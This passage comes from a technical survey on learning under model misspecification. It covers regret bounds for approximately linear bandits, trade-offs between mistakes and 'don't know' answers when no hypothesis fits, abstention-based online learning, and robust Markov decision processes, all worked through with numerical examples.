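
don't-know answers. With 4,000 features and r = 3, that is more than a million. A linear KWIK learner can't keep both its approximation factor and its number of questions small as d grows. If the number of questions is to grow only polynomially in d, the factor has to grow like √d, up to logarithms.

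### A loss in every round

An agent that learns while it acts pays for the multiplied error over and over. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues works in phases. In each phase it computes a near-optimal design for the actions still in play, tries them in those proportions, fits a linear model, and drops every action whose estimate is clearly below the best. Then it doubles the length of the phase and repeats. With k actions, its regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

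√(dT·log(kT)) + D√d·T·log T,

and the last logarithm disappears if the agent knows D.

With 100 features and D = 0.01, the second term is the familiar loss of about 0.1 per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first is 10√T, so both terms reach 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the learning term is 10,000 and the misspecification term is 100,000. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid the second term while the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. Their lower bound has a much smaller constant. With 20,001 actions, it implies a regret of at least 112 over the first 10,000 rounds, or about 0.011 per round. An agent with few actions and a very long run can avoid the term by ignoring the features and testing each action separately.

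Algorithms designed for the realizable case may degrade even more than this. LinUCB, a standard algorithm of this kind, fits a linear model by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate, and takes the action with the highest total. Lattimore and colleagues give a two-feature example in which it fails. The true weights are ½ and −½. In the first half of the run, only one action is available per round, with features (D, 0) in odd rounds and (0, D) in even ones. The linear rewards would be D/2 and −D/2, but errors of size D turn them into −D/2 and D/2, so LinUCB learns weights with the wrong signs. In the second half, it can choose between (2, 1), worth ½, and (0, 0), worth 0. It estimates the value of the first at about −½ and, once the bonus has shrunk, always takes the second, losing ½ per round from then on. The same failure occurs with a smaller D, but the run has to be longer.

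This is another form of the extrapolation from 0.01 to 1. To correct for it, Lattimore and colleagues enlarge the bonus by D times the sum of the absolute weights that the estimate places on past rewards. The modified algorithm's regret is again of order d√T + D√d·T up to logarithms, but the algorithm needs D as an input.

The loss grows further when actions also affect later situations. Lattimore and colleagues bound it at order D√d/(1 − γ)² for an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step and can practise on a simulator. With 100 features, D = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 10, which is the most the agent could earn in total if each reward is at most 1.

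### When the best action stands out

All of these losses depend on a small estimation error being able to cause a wrong choice. If the best action beats every other by a clear margin (the gap), the agent can misjudge rewards and still rank that action first. Zhang and colleagues show that when D is below roughly the gap divided by √d, total regret is, with high probability, at most of order d²/gap, however long the run. For D above roughly the same threshold, they construct problems with very many actions in which any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

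With 100 features and a gap of 1, the constants in the theorem require D to be below about 0.0003, even without noise. Ignoring those constants gives a threshold of about 0.1, which would wrongly suggest that the theorem covers D = 0.01. The result is best read as describing how the threshold scales, rather than its numerical value.

The experiments gave better results than the constants suggest. With 16 features, D = 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, an algorithm that learned from every round had an average regret of 405 after 10,000 rounds and was still accumulating regret at the end. Storing only rounds with uncertainty above a threshold of Γ = 0.05 reduced this to 236, with no regret in the last thousand rounds. But a threshold of 0.13 discarded too much data and led to a regret of 1,790.

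Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on classifying pictures as cats or dogs, using 512 features from a neural network. To keep D small, they used only the pictures that a linear function fitted to within D. At D = 0.01, this left 1,886 of the 12,500 cat pictures. Even D = 0.5 excluded more than 2,000 of them. So the worst-case D can be large on real data even when the linear function is right about most inputs.

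*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) lets the permitted error vary between actions. The model's error at each action may be at most ρ times the gap between that action's expected reward and the best action's, so the model can be less accurate at worse actions but must be exact at the best one. A variant also allows a constant offset. Under the original condition, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, with no term proportional to T, provided ρ is below about 1/(8d√log T). *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* raises this limit to 1/(16√d) with a phased algorithm.

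These conditions are strict. With 100 features, 1/(16√d) is 0.00625, and the paper assumes that rewards differ by at most 1, so the model's error can be no more than 0.00625 even for the worst action. If the conditions hold, the remaining errors cause no permanent loss, because they vanish where the agent spends most of its time.

### Recent work and other ways to count the error

Several recent papers use misspecification as a tool as well as treating it as a problem. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) converts a problem with changing sets of actions into a slightly misspecified one with a fixed set, then applies an algorithm that tolerates the error. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar conversion when each set of actions depends on earlier ones. If the rewards also deviate from linearity by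 up to D, the two errors add, and the regret again contains a term of order D√d·T, up to a logarithmic factor.

Other papers study how misspecification affects the search for good actions. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) bounds the effort needed to find every near-best action, and adjusts the usual least-squares estimate to allow for the nonlinear part. *Interactive Machine Learning* considers how many features to use. Adding features never increases the misspecification, and once the misspecification is below both the target accuracy and half the smallest gap, the problem is harder than a related, exactly linear one by at most a constant factor. In the worst-case guarantees above, though, going from 100 to 400 features doubles √d, so the guarantee improves only if D falls by more than half. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function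 Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies misspecification for agents penalized for straying from a reference policy.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, connect the gap-based results to a more general question, how to learn when something tampers with the rewards. They add up the errors over the run instead of taking the largest one. If C is the sum of the errors at the actions the agent actually takes, regret of order d√T + dC is achievable, up to logarithms, by an agent that knows C or a bound on it. Under the gap-based condition, C is at most ρ times the regret. Substituting this gives

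regret ≤ d√T + dρ·regret,

so if dρ is at most ½, the regret is at most 2d√T. The actual reduction takes more work, but it covers a class of reinforcement-learning problems for which no such result existed before. For bandits, the paper adds a specialized algorithm with the best possible dependence on ρ.

The sum of the errors over all rounds can be far smaller than the worst-case measure suggests. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 rounds the rewards are off by 1, whichever action the agent takes, and that in the other rounds they are exactly linear. Then the worst-case error D is 1, and with d = 100 features the term D√d·T is 100,000, which is more than the agent could lose. For errors that do not depend on the action, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtain a term of √d times the sum of the errors. The errors here sum to 100, so that term is 1,000.

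## Trading mistakes against "don't know" answers when some labels fit no hypothesis

For yes-or-no labels, too, the useful measure is k, the total number of rounds in the run on which the best hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the bar owner has 100 hypotheses about which guest lists lead to fights, and the best of them is right on every evening except five, so k = 5. A learner that knows k can limit itself to k mistakes, but it can't avoid mistakes altogether, and it may have to answer "don't know" much more often than under realizability.

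### Forgiving k errors

Enumeration would delete the best hypothesis at the first exception it observed. To avoid this, the learner can allow each hypothesis k errors. The following rule for N hypotheses and its bound adapt Li and colleagues' argument for enumeration.

1. It counts the errors of each hypothesis, using every label it observes.
2. It discards a hypothesis when its count reaches k + 1.
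3. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, it predicts what they predict. Otherwise it answers ⊥ and observes the label.

The best hypothesis h* never reaches k + 1 errors, so it always remains. Whenever the learner predicts, it gives the same answer as h*, so it is wrong only when h* is wrong, which happens at most k times. Whenever it answers ⊥, the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the label adds an error to at least one count. The counts can reach k + 1 for each of the N − 1 other hypotheses and k for h*, so the number of don't-know answers is at most

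(k + 1)(N − 1) + k.

With N = 100 and k = 5, the owner makes at most 5 mistakes and gives at most 599 don't-know answers, compared with 0 and 99 under realizability. Each further exception adds one mistake and 100 don't-know answers to these limits. Over 10,000 evenings, the limit on don't-know answers exceeds the number of evenings once k reaches 100. So even when a hypothesis is right 99% of the time, the limit doesn't rule out a don't-know answer every evening.

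The proof never uses a label from a round on which the learner predicted, so the rule also works under the KWIK protocol. This depends on k counting rounds. If k counted exceptional inputs instead, only a learner that sees a label every round could limit its mistakes. It could remember the label of each exceptional input and so be wrong about that input only once.

### Why zero mistakes is no longer possible

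Suppose the class contains only one hypothesis, that there is never a fight, and this hypothesis may be wrong once. Any evening with a new guest list could be the exception, so an owner who must never be wrong can't predict "no fight" for a new guest list until the exception has happened. If it never happens, the owner answers ⊥ ("don't know") to new guest lists forever.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, prove the general version, in which up to k inputs may be exceptions to the hypothesis and the learner sees every label. Even when the class has one hypothesis, a learner that guarantees fewer than k mistakes can be forced to abstain (answer ⊥) without limit. The adversary presents a new input every round. If the learner answers ⊥, the label agrees with the hypothesis. If the learner predicts, the label is the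 opposite of its prediction. Each mistake uses up at most one exception, so the adversary still has one left after k − 1 mistakes. Every prediction is therefore a mistake, and the learner must answer ⊥ in all but at most k − 1 rounds. Randomizing doesn't help, since the same result holds for the expected number of mistakes.

For a finite class, allowing k mistakes instead of k − 1 can reduce the number of don't-know answers from unlimited to at most (k + 1)(N − 1) + k.

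### Fewer questions for a few more mistakes

If a learner has to accept some mistakes anyway, it may be worth accepting slightly more to reduce the number of don't-know answers. Sayedi and colleagues showed that, under realizability, a learner that may make m mistakes needs at most (m + 1)N^(1/(m+1)) don't-know answers, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the limit is 999,999 for no mistakes, 2,000 for one and 300 for two.

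A learner allowed one mistake counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no. If the minority has fewer than √N members, it predicts with the majority, and otherwise it answers ⊥. Each ⊥ removes at least √N hypotheses, so there are at most √N of them before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √N hypotheses, so ordinary enumeration then needs fewer than √N further ⊥ answers. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with two eggs can skip floors until the first one breaks, but then has to go up floor by floor, just as a learner with no mistakes left may have to eliminate hypotheses one at a time.

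This method has to examine every hypothesis, which takes too long for large classes, so Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for particular classes. One of them predicts whether a fight will break out at a bar, given that a fight happens whenever at least one troublemaker is present. If no known troublemaker is present and exactly one guest's character is unknown, the algorithm answers ⊥ ("don't know") and uses the label to classify that guest. If there are two or more such guests, it predicts a fight, and if it is wrong, it classifies them all as harmless. With n regulars, it makes M ≤ n/2 mistakes and answers ⊥ at most n − 2M times.

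A single exception can cause this algorithm to make unlimited mistakes, even though the best hypothesis is wrong only once. If a troublemaker comes alone on an evening that happens to stay quiet, the algorithm permanently classifies that person as harmless. It then predicts a quiet evening whenever the troublemaker comes alone, even though it learns each following morning that there was a fight. Seeing every label protects a learner from this only if the algorithm can reverse its earlier conclusions.

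Zhang and Chaudhuri found the best possible trade-off for each class by extending the Littlestone dimension. That dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner under realizability, and it equals the depth of the deepest binary tree of inputs in which every sequence of yes and no answers fits some hypothesis. In the extended version, the adversary also decides in advance which label to give at each input if the learner answers ⊥. The extended dimension is the largest number of rounds on which the adversary can force a mistake or a ⊥ from a learner allowed at most m mistakes.

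An optimal learner calculates how large the dimension could still be after each of its three possible answers, and chooses the answer that makes this smallest. For 100 threshold functions, each of which outputs yes up to a different cut-off and no above it, the dimension is 99 if no mistakes are allowed, 13 with one mistake and 8 with two.

To handle k exceptional inputs, Zhang and Chaudhuri enlarge the class to include every function that differs from some hypothesis on at most k inputs. The truth is then in the enlarged class, and the same algorithm applies. If m is at least k, the mistakes and don't-know answers together number at most

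e(m + 1)·N^(1/(m + 1 − k)),

where e is about 2.72. With N = 100 and k = 5, a learner that may make 5 mistakes gets a limit of 1,631, which is worse than the 599 of the simple rule. But with 6 mistakes the limit falls to 190, and with 7 to 101. The sixth mistake is therefore very valuable to anyone who can afford it.

For infinite classes, more mistakes can be unavoidable. An example is the class of functions that label at most d inputs yes and all others no. If k further inputs are exceptions, the learner can see up to k + d inputs labelled yes and can't tell which of them are exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that for some classes of Littlestone dimension d, a learner allowed fewer than k + d mistakes can again be forced to give an unlimited number of don't-know answers. Their upper bound is weak near this threshold. For d = 3 and k = 5, it allows about 590 million mistakes and don't-know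 answers for a learner that may make 8 mistakes, and 743 for one that may make 16.

### When exceptions are common

If the best hypothesis is wrong on one evening in ten, a learner can't ask its way out of trouble, and the usual goal is low regret. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, study learners that must always predict and see every label. They make no assumptions about the labels, except that the environment fixes each one before the learner makes its randomized prediction. For a finite class, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most

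√(½·T·ln N).

With 100 hypotheses and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound on regret, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best hypothesis, is about 152. If the best hypothesis makes 1,000 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 1,152 on average. In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension. Under realizability, the number of mistakes has a limit that doesn't depend on T.

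A second bound connects the two cases. If the learner knows that the best hypothesis makes at most k mistakes, it can limit its own expected number to

k + √(2k·ln N) + ln N.

For k = 5 and N = 100, this bound is about 16 mistakes, whereas the weighted majority algorithm guarantees at most 28. When k is large, each exception adds close to one mistake, so the guarantee weakens gradually, at almost the slowest possible rate.

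A deterministic learner can't achieve that multiplier. Take two hypotheses, "always yes" and "always no", and an adversary that always contradicts the learner. The learner is wrong every time, while one of the hypotheses is wrong at most half the time. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) traces how successive papers lowered the multiplier from 4.82 to 2 plus smaller terms for learners that see every label. A deterministic learner that can answer ⊥ lowers the multiplier to 1, but the rule that forgives k errors would answer ⊥ every round against this adversary.

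Random label errors do much less damage than a wrong hypothesis class. Suppose that some hypothesis is exactly right but each label has a 25% chance of being flipped. Ben-David and colleagues count the learner's mistakes against the correct labels, not the flipped ones. With 100 hypotheses, the learner makes at most 34 mistakes on average, however long the run, even though about 2,500 of every 10,000 labels are wrong. The bound holds because the flips are independent and each label is more likely to be correct than flipped. Neither condition holds if an adversary chooses where the best hypothesis fails.

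### Putting a price on abstention

Instead of setting separate limits for mistakes and don't-know answers, one can charge 1 for a mistake and a smaller amount c for abstaining, and add up the costs. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, apply this to doctors who can either make a diagnosis or order further tests. Each of their K experts consists of a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. The learner sees no label when it abstains, which is the reverse of KWIK. Its regret against the best expert is still at most

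√(2(c² + 1)·T·ln K).

With 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1, the bound is 305. It would still be 303 if abstaining carried no penalty, so the learner could make hundreds more mistakes than the best expert even when it could abstain in every round without penalty. The bound is far weaker than a limit on mistakes for applications in which one mistake may be irreparable.

Abstention can also reduce regret much further when the learner sees every label and is compared with hypotheses that never abstain. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) shows that if each abstention counts as a fixed fraction c < ½ of a mistake, regret is only of order ln N and does not grow with T. For example, when the labels are coin tosses and the hypotheses are "always yes" and "always no", random guessing makes about 5,000 mistakes over 10,000 rounds. The better hypothesis makes about 4,960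 on average because it is chosen in hindsight, and this advantage produces regret of order √T. Abstaining every round with c = 0.49 counts as 4,900 mistakes, fewer than either. Abstention helps most when the hypotheses are so evenly matched that the better one is hard to find.

### Learning from only some of the labels

Weighting mistakes against abstentions doesn't solve the problem of inputs that no hypothesis gets right. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) lets the hypotheses themselves abstain. For example, a hypothesis about the bar might abstain whenever a stranger is present. The benchmark is the hypothesis that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. One always exists because the class includes the hypothesis that abstains on everything. As in KWIK, the learner sees a label only when it abstains. But ⊥ is meant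 to be temporary in KWIK, while here the learner may keep abstaining on difficult inputs forever.

The algorithm discards a hypothesis as soon as a label shows it to be wrong. If the remaining hypotheses all give the same answer, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it abstains with probability p to obtain a label, and otherwise gives the answer of any one of them. A hypothesis that is often wrong will therefore probably be discarded after about 1/p errors. The algorithm makes on the order of N/p mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, and abstains about pT more times than the benchmark. Choosing p well gives T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions for any μ between 0 and 1, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on N. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these exponents.

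The constants are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, a million rounds, p = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees only that there are at most about 890,000 mistakes. The bound shows how mistakes grow over very long runs, but is of little use for a run of ordinary length.

A spam filter gets one-sided feedback, because users can report spam that it delivers but may never notice a legitimate message that it hides. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) prove that, with such feedback, every class falls into one of three groups when the best hypothesis makes k mistakes over T rounds. For easy classes, the best achievable number of mistakes is proportional to k. For hard ones, it is of order k + √T with randomized predictions and √(kT) + √T with deterministic ones, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For the rest, it is proportional to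 T, so even the best learner is wrong in a constant fraction of rounds.

The gap between randomized and deterministic learners comes from unobserved mistakes. Let k = 25 be the number of exceptions, and divide T = 10,000 messages into 20 phases of 500. In each phase, a different hypothesis recommends delivering every message, and all the others recommend hiding them. Every message the filter delivers turns out to be spam. If it delivers at least 25 messages in every phase, it makes at least 500 mistakes. If it delivers fewer than 25 in some phase, all the messages it hid in that phase could have been legitimate. It would then have made at least 476 mistakes there, while the hypothesis that recommended delivering them would have made at most 24. An adversary can work out in advance which messages a deterministic filter will hide, so it can force at least 476 mistakes, whereas k + √T is only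 125.

In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and chooses which labels to request. Under realizability, it can need far fewer labels than a learner that receives labelled examples at random. To find a cut-off on a line with an error rate of 0.001, the learner with random examples needs on the order of 1,000 labels, while an active learner can use binary search and needs about 10.

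Misspecification can destroy this advantage even when the labels contain no noise and the class has only two functions. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, credit this result to Kääriäinen (2006). Suppose the two functions are "always yes" and "always no", and the correct answers follow a complicated fixed pattern that makes one function right on 50.1% of inputs. To a learner that doesn't know the pattern, each label is like the toss of a slightly biased coin. Finding the better function takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, where ε is the permitted excess error. For ε = 0.001 that is about a million labels, and choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help.

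Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy restore the savings by allowing the final classifier to abstain, with each abstention counted as a loss of ½ − p. In the example, abstaining everywhere gives an average loss of 0.49, which is lower than the better function's error rate of 49.9%, so the learner no longer needs to know which function is better. For cut-offs on a line, the number of labels is then of order (1/p²)·ln²(1/ε), whatever the truth is. The same holds for other classes if their disagreement coefficient stays bounded, which roughly means that functions close to the best one differ from it only in a small region.

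An abstention penalty of 0.49 is enough in theory, but it makes 1/p² equal to 10,000. For ε = 0.001, the expression is then about 480,000, not much less than a million. With a penalty of 0.4, it is about 4,800. These figures leave out constants, but abstention seems to need a noticeably smaller penalty than guessing before it saves many labels at moderate accuracy. Without abstention, the savings persist under misspecification only under strict conditions, including that any two functions in the class differ on a bounded number of inputs.

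### Unusual inputs among ordinary ones

A worst-case adversary makes many of these problems harder than they are in practice, where most inputs are ordinary. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this with a stream of inputs from a fixed probability distribution, into which an adversary may inject any number of others. The learner doesn't know which inputs the adversary injected. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on inputs from the distribution. Similarly, a doctor should diagnose common illnesses but may decline to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms.

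The bounds here depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs on a line, although an adversary that controls every input can force unlimited mistakes on that class. Goel and colleagues describe a learner whose mistakes and false abstentions over T rounds total on the order of d²·ln T if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to order d·ln T. For d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, its learner makes at most 32 mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average.

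According to *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), when the learner doesn't know the distribution, the total error must be at least of order √T, even for some classes with d = 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total error of order T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these bounds for adversaries that choose their injections in advance. Their learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) false abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and no learner can do better in general.

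All of these results assume that some hypothesis labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. Montasser allows arbitrary labels instead. The learner uses brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose a hypothesis from below and above. For each bracket, it creates an expert that predicts where the two functions agree and abstains where they differ. When the expert predicts, it gives the same answer as the enclosed hypothesis, so it is wrong only when that hypothesis is wrong. The learner builds brackets whose functions rarely differ on the inputs seen so far, then picks an expert at random to follow, giving less weight to those that have made mistakes.

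For classes with suitable brackets, such as linear classifiers, the learner makes on the order of T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best hypothesis over T rounds, and about as many false abstentions. When some hypothesis fits every label, the same method reduces both to the order of √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes 10,000 extra mistakes and 10,000 false abstentions in the first case, and 1,000 of each in the second.

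The loss is much smaller if exceptions are rare. When the best hypothesis makes k mistakes, a refined version of the bound limits the learner's expected excess mistakes to order

√(k·L·T^α) + L·T^α,

where L grows only logarithmically with T for linear classifiers. The second term is the bound under realizability, and it is the larger one as long as k is below L·T^α. With α = ½ and a million rounds, the best hypothesis can therefore make 1,000 mistakes without changing the order of the excess. The limit on false abstentions, of order T^(1−α) plus a smaller term, doesn't depend on k at all, whereas the rule that forgives k errors needs up to N more don't-know answers for each exception.

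## From an approximate model to the loss of a policy

In most of the bounds so far, a wrong prediction adds to the loss only in the round in which the learner makes it. When an agent's actions affect later situations, one misjudged probability can reduce its reward for the rest of the run. The bound on the loss still grows in proportion to the model's error, but the multiplier can be in the thousands. The simplest proofs also require the model to be accurate everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

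### How small errors add up over time

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, rewards, and a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state for each state s and action a. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

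Suppose an agent's model has the right rewards, but its distribution for the next state differs from P(s, a) by up to η in variation distance. The simulation lemma limits how wrong the model can be about the value of a policy. Let G be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the policy's true value and its value in the model. In both cases, the value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves two sources of error. The model uses slightly wrong probabilities when it averages over next states, and this changes the average by at most η/(1 − γ). It may also be wrong by up to G about the value of each next state. Therefore

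G ≤ γ(η/(1 − γ) + G), which rearranges to G ≤ γη/(1 − γ)².

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves the same lemma with matrices. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, so an error of 0.001 at each step can change a policy's value by about 10 out of a possible 100.

The bound is nearly tight in some cases. Consider a machine that pays 1 per step until it breaks and 0 forever after, with a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step. With γ = 0.99, its true value is about 91, but a model in which it never breaks gives 100. With γ = 0.999, the true value is about 500 and the model gives 1,000.

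An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much. The same factor of two arises when an agent picks a single action from inaccurate predictions. Suppose the agent can use either of two machines, and its model gives each a 0.1% chance of breaking per step. In fact, one never breaks and the other has a 0.2% chance. The machines are equally good under the model, so the agent may choose the worse one and get 83.5 instead of 100. The general bound on this loss is 2γη/(1 − γ)², which is 19.8 here.

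Much of the multiplier comes from allowing for irreparable errors, since the derivation lets the next state be worth anything from 0 to 100. If someone can always repair the machine, so that the policy's values in the best and worst states differ by at most 5, the first source of error shrinks to 5η and the bound on G falls from 9.9 to about 0.5.

### Exploring what the model does not cover

An agent usually has to learn its model while it acts. Walsh and colleagues describe how a KWIK learner can guide the agent's exploration through a scheme called Rmax.

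1. For each state and action, the agent asks the learner for the distribution of the next state.
2. If the learner makes a prediction, the agent puts it into its model. If the learner answers ⊥, the model instead leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
4. When it takes an action for which the learner answered ⊥, it observes the next state and gives this to the learner as a label.

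The imaginary rewards make the agent try unfamiliar actions that might lead to something better than what it already knows. If the computed policy has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar action, the learner will probably get a label soon, and it can answer ⊥ on only a limited number of such visits. If the chance is small, the policy mostly stays where the predictions are accurate, so by the simulation lemma it is close to optimal. Walsh and colleagues report that, with high probability, the agent takes only polynomially many suboptimal actions.

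Szita and Szepesvári proved that an efficient model learner still produces an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm when no hypothesis is exactly right, provided the learner meets their agnostic version of the KWIK standard. The standard Rmax argument shows how the gap affects the result. Suppose the learner's predictions are within rη + ε of the truth in variation distance, where r is its approximation factor. Let u be the chance that the agent's policy reaches an unfamiliar action, with later arrivals discounted. Then the policy loses at most

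2γ(rη + ε)/(1 − γ)² + u/(1 − γ)

compared with the best one. The first term comes from planning with an inaccurate model. The second is there because the model may promise up to 1/(1 − γ) for an unfamiliar action that is really worth nothing. If u is below 1%, the second term is at most 1 for γ = 0.99. If u is at least 1%, the agent reaches an unfamiliar action at least once in 100 attempts on average. A limit of B don't-know answers thus allows about 100B attempts with such policies.

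The loss is proportional to η, but the multipliers from the learner and the horizon also multiply each other. With γ = 0.99, r = 2 and η = 0.001, misspecification alone contributes about 40 out of a possible 100. With r = 10, the bound exceeds 100 and so guarantees nothing. B may also be far larger than under realizability, as it was for the class whose tiny offsets identified the true hypothesis.

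A learner that deletes the nearly correct hypothesis, as enumeration can, may do even worse. If it then predicts that a good action leads to no reward, the agent has no reason to try that action, because optimism only helps with actions for which the learner outputs "I don't know".

### Planning for the worst probabilities

Rmax is a poor choice when an unfamiliar action could be disastrous, because it assumes that the action is as good as possible. A robust Markov decision process instead assumes the worst transition probabilities within a given error tolerance, and Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed policies for this case. The agent starts with an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities it considers plausible, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the agent picks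 a policy and an adversary then picks the probabilities.

The calculation is simplest if the set is SA-rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state and action separately. Let U(s, a) contain the plausible distributions for state s and action a. The best worst-case value V(s) then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

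The sum is over all next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. The agent can solve either equation by starting with any values and repeatedly replacing them with the right-hand side, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If U(s, a) contains every distribution within η of the model's, the agent can easily compute the minimum by moving probability η from the best next states to the worst one.

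Without some form of rectangularity, the agent may not be able to find a single best action for each state separately. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, two states depend on the same unknown number, and the worst value for one state is the best for the other. An agent that starts in the second state should always take the first of that state's two actions. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose between them by a coin toss, because the adversary then cannot harm it in both states at once.

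This method requires the truth to be in the uncertainty set, but not in the original hypothesis class. Suppose the agent has found a model in its class that is within η of the truth for every state and action. If the uncertainty set is all transition probabilities within η of that model, it contains the truth, so the robust policy's real value is at least its worst-case value. Every member of the set is within 2η of the truth, so by the simulation lemma the best policy's worst-case value is at most 2γη/(1 − γ)² below its real value. The robust policy has the highest worst-case value, so it loses at most 2γη/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy.

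This equals the 19.8 bound on the loss from ordinary planning when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001. Ordinary planning with the simulation lemma also gives a lower limit on the policy's real value, but robust planning makes the guaranteed value as high as possible.

### The price of caution

To get this guarantee, the agent may give up reward when the true environment is better than the worst case. Suppose it can choose between a thoroughly tested job that always yields 0.85 per step, worth 85 in total, and a machine that yields 1 per step until it breaks. In the model, the machine has a 0.1% chance of breaking per step, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 0.2%. In the worst case the machine is worth 83.5, so the robust agent takes the job. If the model is right, the agent loses 6 by this choice. If the machine never breaks, the agent loses 15. Choosing the job gains at most 1.5, when the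 true chance of breaking is 0.2%.

A larger set can make the guarantee very weak. If γ = 0.99 and the set allows every action to have a 1% chance of leading to a permanent state with no reward, no policy has a worst-case value above about 50.

Rectangularity can add to the pessimism by forcing the uncertainty set to include combinations of errors that could never occur together. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent returns to a fork every second step. One action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses by a coin toss gets 24.9. An agent that tosses a coin only the first time, and learns from the reward which action is good, gets 49.3. But an SA-rectangular set that contains both possibilities must also contain a world in which both actions lead to the state with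 reward 0. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, so the robust Bellman equation doesn't rank the policy that learns above any other.

Less restrictive conditions can keep such connections. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers S-rectangular sets, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all its actions. Such a set can require that one of the two actions at the fork is good. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses d-rectangular sets for models in which every transition distribution is a mixture of d basic distributions, weighted by the features. The adversary can alter each basic distribution within a limited variation distance, which changes the transitions for every state and action that uses it. This rules out many combinations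 that a separate set for each state and action would allow, but it also excludes true environments whose transitions aren't such mixtures.

The way a set measures distance also affects which model errors it covers. Some sets use variation distance, and others use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, KL sets contain only distributions that give probability zero to every outcome with probability zero under the central model, so they provide no protection against failures that the model rules out completely. Variation-distance sets have no such restriction. If the central model gives a machine no chance of breaking, a KL set around it excludes any machine that sometimes breaks, no matter how large the set is, but a variation-distance set of radius 0.001 includes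 a machine with a 0.1% chance of breaking.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) cites an earlier upper bound on the data needed for robust planning. The bound is of order |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted loss. It was proved for a kind of uncertainty set other than KL, and the paper stresses that results for one kind may not apply to another. For ordinary planning, *Reinforcement Learning* gives matching upper and lower bounds of order |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary planning needs a million samples per state-action pair, while the robust bound is ten billion. The robust figure is only an upper bound, so robust planning may need fewer samples than that.

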